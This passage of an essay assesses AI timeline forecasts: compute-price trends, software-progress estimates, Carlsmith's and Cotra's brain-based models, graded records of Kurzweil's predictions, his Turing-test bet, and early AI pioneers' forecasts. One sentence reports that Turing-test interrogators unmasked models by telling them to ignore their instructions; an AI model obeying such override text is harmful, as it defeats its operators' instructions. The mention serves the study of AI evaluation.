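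Over six years, cheaper chips alone would have multiplied training compute by about 11, while the trend in training compute among the top models rose by a factor of about 10,000. Epoch's quarterly figures for AI chip purchases add up to about $39 billion in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025.

Kurzweil held the budget fixed at $1,000, so his curve could not show any of this. It also omits improvements in software. Researchers measure software progress by how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same ability. If the requirement falls to a third, the same chips can do what once took three times as many, and researchers say that "effective compute" has tripled.

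Estimates of that rate vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates, all of which imply that the requirement falls three- to fourfold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16- to 60-fold by tracking the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He says his guess could change from day to day.

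The three factors multiply, so their contributions can be compared by counting doublings. If software improves threefold a year, effective compute doubles about four times a year. Bigger budgets account for 1.8 of these doublings, software for 1.6 and cheaper chips for 0.6. Cheaper chips contribute less than a fifth of the doublings on any of the estimates.

| Software improvement per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share owed to cheaper chips |
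|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 8-fold | 19% |
| 3-fold | 16-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 52-fold | 10% |
| 60-fold (top of MIRI's range) | 310-fold | 7% |

Software progress and spending are harder to separate than the table implies. Ho describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older network, the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing for the same result in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. An idea from 2017 can therefore keep producing "software progress" for years if someone pays for larger runs. The experiment used runs far smaller than those of commercial models, so how far the effect extends is a guess. Ho also thinks much of the progress came from better training data rather than new algorithms.

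### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know when AI might match people. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods:

- The mechanistic method asks how much computing it would take to model the brain's neurons and connections in enough detail to reproduce what they do.
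- The functional method starts from a part that computers can already imitate to some extent, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain.
- The limit method works from the brain's energy supply. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information (Landauer's principle), so a given supply of energy puts a ceiling on the computing.
- The communication method uses the rate at which signals travel within the brain. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

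Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, relied mostly on the mechanistic method, which suggested that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. These are estimates of what would be enough, and a clever enough program might need less. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

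Dettmers, who had called Kurzweil's figure far too low, gave an estimate well outside this range. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* reports it as 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he considered an underestimate and out of reach this century.

The next table extends the measured trend in 16-bit performance per dollar to each of these figures.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | When $1,000 buys it |
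|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 10¹⁴ | 2026 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | About 2032 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | About 2038 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | About 2044 |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | About 2067 |

Kurzweil could fairly say that the $1,000 forecast came true this year, seven years late, by the figure for the brain he adopted in 2024. It will come true around 2039 by the figure he used when he made the forecast.

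AI laboratories aren't limited to $1,000 of hardware, though. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch's dashboard. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so on paper the site exceeds even Dettmers's 10²¹ and could run 1.5 million brains by Carlsmith's middle figure.

This doesn't settle the matter, because someone also has to produce the software, and in machine learning that takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. He also points out that a computer can't make use of its speed without enough memory and fast enough connections to it.

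### Biological anchors

In her 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra asked in what year a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model. She explained on the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that she meant one that would make economic growth about ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

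She first estimated how much computing the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she looked for biological processes that had already produced an intelligent brain, or that suggested how large an artificial one must be. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out these "anchors" and the weight she gave each.

| Anchor | Assumption | Training compute (median, operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
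| Lifetime | Training takes about as much as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes from minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes from days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
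| Evolution | Training takes as much as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The simplest anchor is the lifetime anchor. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ in total. Cotra raised this figure greatly because engineers' first attempts are usually much less efficient than nature's. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any one time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.

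The neural network anchors carry most of the weight, 65% between them. For these,

training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much as a person takes in during one second. Cotra set F near the equivalent figure for the brain. D is the number of examples the model must learn from, which she assumed grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model. H is the "effective horizon length", or how long it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This takes about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to manage research projects. Cotra said H was her largest source of uncertainty, because it could lie anywhere between one second and a billion seconds.

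The second step was to estimate when someone could afford the necessary computing. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending to rise rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these assumptions imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

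Cotra then combined the spread of requirements with the growth in what developers could afford, and got about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

### Cotra's revision, and where the model erred

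Two years later, Cotra moved her median to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). That took her roughly from the long view to the decade view of the time. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had put the chance by 2036 at 15%.

Her main reason was that she no longer thought a model had to do nearly everything a remote worker does. Automating most of AI research would be enough, she thought, because that would soon produce the remaining abilities. AI research also seemed learnable from quick feedback, which favoured the short horizons. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which is equivalent to about eight years of price decline at the rate she assumed.

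Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgement. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and rarely that they were too early. She also suspected she was updating too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier view look unreasonable.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) concludes that the most damaging error in Cotra's forecast was her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the later measurements he used put the rate at about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. Alexander argues that the test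 was easy and had little left to gain, and that progress at the frontier was faster. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, also criticized the model's structure because Cotra used a wide range of values for the training requirement but single numbers for the rates of improvement. This made the model's forecast too certain. It put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

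An error in the growth rate of effective compute matters more than an error in the anchor, the estimated training requirement. If the requirement is a thousand times higher, the date slips by about seven and a half years when effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but by under three years when it grows twelvefold.

The twelvefold figure appears in John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which put Epoch's measurements into a successor to Cotra's model. Tom Davidson published that successor in 2023. It added the help that AI gives to AI research and predicted full automation around 2040. Alexander says that Epoch's numbers bring the date forward to 2030, and he takes this as a partial vindication of the method. But by Crox's account, the measured rates only move the date to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from his assumption that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about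 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he admits is hard to ground in evidence. That assumption cuts the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², so the most influential correction to the model still depends on a judgement about how much computing is enough.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from the same month, objects that the requirement was always the hard part and that the model got it wrong. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, explains how that could happen. Cotra's estimate was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020, but hardly anything in it came from them. She judged how far machine learning lagged behind the brain by comparing other inventions with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000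 or 2040, even though, by her own assumptions, twenty years of better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of about 250.

### What hardware can date

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count trends in computing among the inputs with real predictive value, because these trends follow from the economics of hardware. They also call for independent testing of the models that turn those trends into dates for AGI. They are right to separate the trends from the models, as Cotra's anchors show.

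GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The largest runs have since grown ten-thousandfold, to about 10²⁷. If software has improved threefold a year, such a run is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ operations with the methods of 2020. Developers therefore passed the lifetime anchor, 10²⁸, in about 2025. The world economy isn't doubling every two and a half years, so that anchor was too low, unless the effects are delayed.

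At today's rates, the short-horizon anchor would come within reach in about 2028, the medium one in about 2031 and the long one in about 2033. Evolution's total computation would follow in 2036, but by then the cost of a training run would have grown about 100,000-fold, to more than anyone could pay. Better data on chips, budgets and software would make these dates more precise, but would not show which anchor is right or whether general intelligence needs something that no amount of training with present methods will supply.

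## How Kurzweil's own predictions turned out

Forecasting human-level AI still requires judging how much computing is enough and when the software will be ready, so a forecaster's record matters as well as his data. Kurzweil's record is unusually full. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he described life in 2009, 2019 and 2029 in the present tense, and the first two of those years have passed. He gave himself a score of 86% for 2009. Volunteers scored his 2009 predictions between 30% and 42%, and his 2019 predictions at about 24%.

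### Kurzweil's marks for himself

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil answered that the book contained 108 and that it was unfair to single out seven. He marked 89 of them "entirely correct" and 13 more "essentially correct", his term for predictions he expected to come true a few years late. He rated three partially correct, two about ten years off and one wrong. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, described the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* and calculated that the first two categories made up 94.4% of the predictions.

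That October, Kurzweil published a longer analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He now counted 147 predictions for 2009: 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that his admirers often repeat. Both analyses covered the same book and the same year, so his score fell eight points from January because he divided the text differently and graded the predictions again.

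Kurzweil marked correct his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", explaining that people carry phones in their pockets and wear music players on their sleeves. He gave a travel jacket with 18 pockets as one example. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct after counting the printer on the desk and adding that a single device would soon contain several processors. He insisted that three-dimensional chips were already in common use, and in the same passage cited a forecast that one main type would reach 6% of the market by 2015.

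Rennie's main complaint was that many of the predictions come true only if read so loosely that they were already true when Kurzweil made them. In 2005 Kurzweil told the TED conference that "By 2010 computers will disappear." Taken literally, that was false. If he meant that phones and other small devices would take over some of computers' work, that was already happening, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002. Rennie also found Kurzweil inconsistent about how literally to read his predictions. Kurzweil accused his critics of reading him too literally, but when they pointed out that hardly anyone wore glasses that project images into the eye, he replied that he had never written that such displays would be common.

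Rennie was less fair about Kurzweil's best-known success. In a 1990 book, Kurzweil wrote that portable computers would become gateways to international networks of libraries and databases. Rennie objected that the French had almost three million terminals for Minitel, a national online service, by 1987. But a Minitel terminal was neither portable nor connected to the world's libraries, and Kurzweil deserves some credit for predicting both. He also deserves credit for predicting in the same book that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

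### Other people's marks

Kurzweil was right that you can't measure a forecaster's record by picking out the failures. Someone other than the forecaster should grade every prediction. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised two such assessments.

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Armstrong told them to work in a random order and not to penalise triviality, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true (*Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*). Of their grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded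 that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own forecasts.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the 2019 predictions, this time with 105 statements. His call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, asked them to judge the world as it stood in 2019 and ignore the pandemic. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 sent in grades and 24 of those graded every statement, which made 3,078 judgements in all. The assessors included Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects human-level AI soon, so they weren't all sceptical of fast progress. The technology site Slashdot reported the grades as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The assessors were unanimous on five statements, all of which they graded false.

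Dan Luu, a software engineer who compared the records of well-known futurists, rated Kurzweil's predictions most harshly. *Futurist predictions* (Luu, 2022) uses the Wikipedia list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited in support of the 86%. Luu could rate 59 of them and found 4 correct, or 7%. Counting three borderline cases as correct would raise that to 7 out of 62. He required every part of a prediction to be true. For example, Kurzweil had forecast computers in sizes from rings and pins to credit cards and books, and Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived. Kurzweil had rated nearly the same sentence "essentially correct".

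| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong's second group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Various | 59 | 7% | 93% |

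Luu also criticized Armstrong's method. In the first round most volunteers graded fewer than half of the statements, and by Luu's count the 506 grades work out to only about three per statement. This is a good reason not to rely on the difference between 42% and 30%. For the 2019 round, he objected that Armstrong had pooled all the grades even though assessors could skip statements. He preferred to average each statement's grades, and by that method only 3 of the 105 statements count as "true".

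The second objection is weaker. Only four of the 34 assessors skipped around, and leaving them out doesn't change the shares. Averaging also pulls any statement on which people disagree towards the middle of the scale. Under Luu's own method, only 32 statements (30%) are plainly "false", although 52% of the individual grades were "false". Armstrong's pooled shares are the better summary of what the assessors thought.

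None of these percentages measures skill, because nobody has a baseline to compare them with. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance for statements this specific, and he suspected that most people writing in 1999 would have done much worse on 2019. Luu replied that the correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as the economy not collapsing or cochlear implants being in wide use by 2019. Many of the statements also depend on one another. A reader of Armstrong's first report gave an example. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009 and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The reader marked the first statement false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half credit even though the change he predicted hadn't happened.

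Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", and called him "too aggressive overall, but with some notable hits". Luu thinks this is too generous. Karnofsky's rating seems about right for the 2009 predictions and somewhat generous for the 2019 ones.

### What he gets right and what he gets wrong

| Prediction | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Individuals primarily use portable computers" | 2009 | True. Laptops began to outsell desktops in 2008 |
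| "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional" | 2009 | True |
| People commonly use "translating telephone technology" | 2009 | Late. The first phone apps appeared that year |
| "Massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use" | 2019 | Half true. Neural networks were, genetic algorithms weren't |
| "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" | 2009 | False |
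| "Computers are now largely invisible and are embedded everywhere" | 2019 | False |
| "Three-dimensional nanotube lattices are now a prevalent form of computing circuitry" | 2019 | False. Chips are still silicon |

In 2020 another reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed that Kurzweil overestimates how much hardware and biology will change but does better on software, which fits these examples. The reader noted that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good enough for ordinary conversation only in the previous few years, and doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them from the methods of the time. Those successes owe a lot to deep learning, so Kurzweil was right about the abilities and their rough date without knowing how they would be achieved.

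His worst failures were predictions that depended on new physical technology. He expected images projected onto the retina to give full-immersion virtual reality by 2010, and the 2019 assessors rated his predictions about virtual reality especially poorly. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) lists his prediction that computers would be built into walls, chairs, jewelry and bodies. His predictions about medicine did no better; in 1999 he predicted a life expectancy of over a hundred by 2019. His prediction about brain scanning is harder to grade. He wrote that by 2019 researchers would have made significant progress in reverse-engineering the brain and used the results to design neural networks. Neuroscience has progressed, but today's AI systems owe little to brain scans.

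One reader statistically searched the grades of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 for groups that did well or badly together and found no dominant ones. Some predictions about software and communication failed because people didn't want what was possible. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. Both predictions were wrong that year but came true in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and offices, although the technology had barely changed.

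Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI is about software, the group in which his predictions do better. Even in that group, though, most of what he predicted arrived late, and the length of the delay matters a lot for a date of 2029.

### A decade early, or half as fast?

Kurzweil's defence is that being a few years out doesn't matter much. In his 2010 essay he described a film he was making, in which an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He asked whether he or the critics who think it will take centuries would then have been right. He would have a strong case against those critics. But a four-year error, though small in a forecast made thirty years ahead, is large in one made ten years ahead, as most of his "essentially correct" predictions were. He had forecast a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. The fastest machine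 in 2010 was about an eighth as fast, and IBM planned to have one of the predicted speed running in 2012.

Kurzweil's supporters often claim that he describes the future correctly but places it ten years too early. Another reading is that change takes twice as long as he expects. His predictions for 2009 don't easily show which is right, because he made them ten years ahead and both readings move them to 2019. The two readings give different dates for his predictions about later years.

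| Kurzweil's date, given in 1999 | If he is ten years early | If change takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

Some of what Kurzweil predicted for 2009 came true on time, including the switch to portable computers. If everything arrived ten years late, none of his new predictions would have, because the world of 2009 would have matched his picture of 1999. Computing per dollar is a clearer test because it is a number. By the start of 2026, chips had taken 21 years to make the progress his 2005 curve projected for the first 11, a little over half the pace he expected. The delay is still growing, which fits the second reading better than a fixed one.

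Neither reading works for some of his other predictions. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Both readings would move the date from 2011 to 2021, but the prediction hadn't come true by then either. Luu points out that by 2016 Kurzweil had changed the date to 2029, which moved it back eighteen years in the fifteen years since he made the prediction.

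Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039. Kurzweil's score should rise over time whatever the reason for his errors, because most of the predictions stay true once they come true, so a higher score alone would not vindicate him. If his predictions were about ten years early, most of the list would have to be true by 2029.

Applying either correction mechanically to AGI, which would give 2039 or 2059, would be a mistake because both average over predictions about virtual reality, medicine and nanotubes, and AI has received far more money than Kurzweil's curves assumed. His record shows that the dates he predicts are almost never too late, and that his confidence in a date is poor evidence for it.

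### The bet with Mitch Kapor

One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 is the subject of a bet administered by the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. In 2002 Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

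Alan Turing left the details of his 1950 test vague, so Kurzweil and Kapor had to write their own rules for their bet. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets them out. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or his nominee, Kapor or his, and a third member they agree on. The committee picks three human judges and three human "foils", whom the judges don't know and who compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. The candidates may lie about their lives. The humans must have no help from machines, and the computer must contain no biological neurons.

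The computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking test is harder than it looks. Even a machine that imitated people perfectly, so that the judges' rankings were pure chance, would pass the ranking test in only 9 trials out of 16 on average, because it has to match or beat two of three real people and bad luck will often put it lower. A session must include at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. In three trials, such a machine would have a 92% chance of passing the ranking test at least once and an 18% chance of passing it every time. The committee would need to settle the required number of passes before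 a close result.

The foundation, Kurzweil or a committee member may call a test session at any time, but Kurzweil or the committee member would have to find the money for a session they called. The foundation does not have to run more than two sessions before a final one in 2029. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of that year.

### Has a machine already passed?

For decades no chatbot came close to passing the Turing test. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) recounts that the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which chatbots tried to fool expert judges, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Kurzweil had something to gain from agreeing, but he found the program lacking and posted a transcript. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014),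 he expected a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed.

The best experiments so far are by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays participants in research. The two groups played 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes decided which was the human. Interrogators guessing at random would pick the AI 50% of the time.

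The researchers gave some of the models a "persona" prompt to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, seldom writes more than a few words and knows little about the world. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) includes a version of the test with 205 participants and 15-minute games, added after critics objected that five minutes was too short. This version used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

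| AI system | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human almost three times out of four. Newspapers and magazines reported that this settled the question, including The Week in *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026). GPT-4.5 passed by the standard Jones and Bergen had set in advance, which is a fair reading of Turing's own description, which mentions five minutes of questioning.

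The five-minute games don't settle the bet, partly because nobody ran them under its rules but mainly because they were easier for the AI. A judge in the bet would spend two hours with each candidate, while these interrogators had five minutes for two candidates at once. An interrogator and a candidate typically exchanged eight messages. Most interrogators made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the system to ignore its instructions, and a judge with two hours could try both many times. An AI playing a teenager of few words would also struggle to satisfy a determined judge for that long.

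It is unclear whether more time would expose the models. Llama 3.1 is the only language model tested in both five-minute and fifteen-minute games, and its score with Prolific participants fell from 65% in the shorter games to 56% in the longer ones. With about 150 games of each length, the drop could be due to chance. Interrogators who knew about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than the others, which counts against the idea that better-informed judges would easily win. Jones and Bergen call for tests of an hour or more, with expert judges and rewards for accuracy.

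More capable models won't necessarily do better on the test. Without the persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. Not knowing something an AI should know was one of the better clues that a witness was human, so a model has to hide what it knows. Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, said of the test that "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." Kurzweil adopted it in 2002 as a measure of human-level intelligence, but passing it no longer shows that a system has reached that level. He could win the bet with a well-coached mimic that falls short of AGI, or lose it in a world with AGI if nobody had trained a system to pass for an ordinary person for two hours.

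The bet is still open, and forecasters favour Kurzweil. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 525 forecasters put the chance at 85% in late October 2025. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, the market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. It pays out only if the Long Now Foundation declares Kurzweil the winner, so traders also had to consider whether anyone would organise the test properly and on time. A separate Metaculus question covers a long Turing test with informed judges who try to expose the machine. Its median date was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than an even chance by Kurzweil's deadline.

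## How other dated forecasts of AI turned out

Kurzweil often sets dates too early, as did several founders of AI research. They expected machines to match people within a few decades, but those decades passed long ago without it happening. In the past few years, however, AI has improved faster than almost all forecasters expected, at least in mathematics and programming.

### The founders' forecasts

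In a 1957 talk written with his colleague Allen Newell, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes in full. He predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. He also predicted that critics would accept music written by a computer as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements".

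Simon and Newell had some reason for confidence, because they had already helped to write a program that found proofs of theorems. But their chess prediction took forty years to come true, with Deep Blue's victory in 1997, and AI indisputably met their prediction about important theorems only this year. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an email exchange about the chess prediction, Simon still called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

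In a more famous forecast, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up many early predictions in their original sources for Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving. Simon was forecasting which jobs would be worth automating, and that part of the passage has proved much more accurate than the famous sentence, which was wrong.

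In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. He expected such a machine to design a better one and so set off an explosion of progress. In 1962 he put the explosion in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970 his date moved two years later for every year that passed.

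Marvin Minsky, who co-organised the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Critics more often quote a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which he supposedly promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found good reasons to believe him. The article called Alan Turing "Ronald", and it described a robot that could barely travel down a straight corridor as fit to explore the moon.

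| Forecaster | Stated | Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer is chess champion | 1967 | 30 years late |
| Good | 1959 | Useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can | 1980 | Missed |
| Good | 1962 | Explosion of machine-led progress | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky | 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Missed |
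| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1995 | No job that people do better than robots | About 2040 | Open |

Hans Moravec, a Carnegie Mellon University roboticist from a later generation, reasoned much as Kurzweil did. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy believed in the early 1970s that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec was trying to make a computer see in three dimensions and could tell it was far too slow even for that. He began to estimate how much computing human-level AI would take.

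In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need ten trillion operations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2030. If 16-bit operations are comparable to the ones he counted, AI chips reached that price in about 2019, so his hardware forecast was a decade too late, whereas Kurzweil's was too early. A decade after the book, Moravec was predicting cheap machines with the necessary power in the 2020s. He made his boldest forecast in a 1995 interview collected by Elon University, where he said that robots would match or beat people at every job by around 2040, which is still fourteen years away.

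### Who was right at the time

Most researchers were less optimistic than the famous quotations suggest. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, so the largest group was right. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* treats the survey as substantial evidence that the handful of well-known early forecasters were unusually optimistic.

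Some prominent people were sceptical too. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He suspected that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages needed a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. Modern neural networks roughly fit that description. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that AI researchers kept repeating a cycle in which early successes led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties.

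At the time, it would have been hard to know whether to believe Dreyfus or the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, who included Shannon, Minsky and McCarthy. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares them. In 1955 the organisers proposed that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. They were the leading experts, had built working machines and programs, and broke the problem into sensible parts. Dreyfus had no training in the subject and was rude about it. He was right, even though the organisers should have been more reliable by any reasonable standard.

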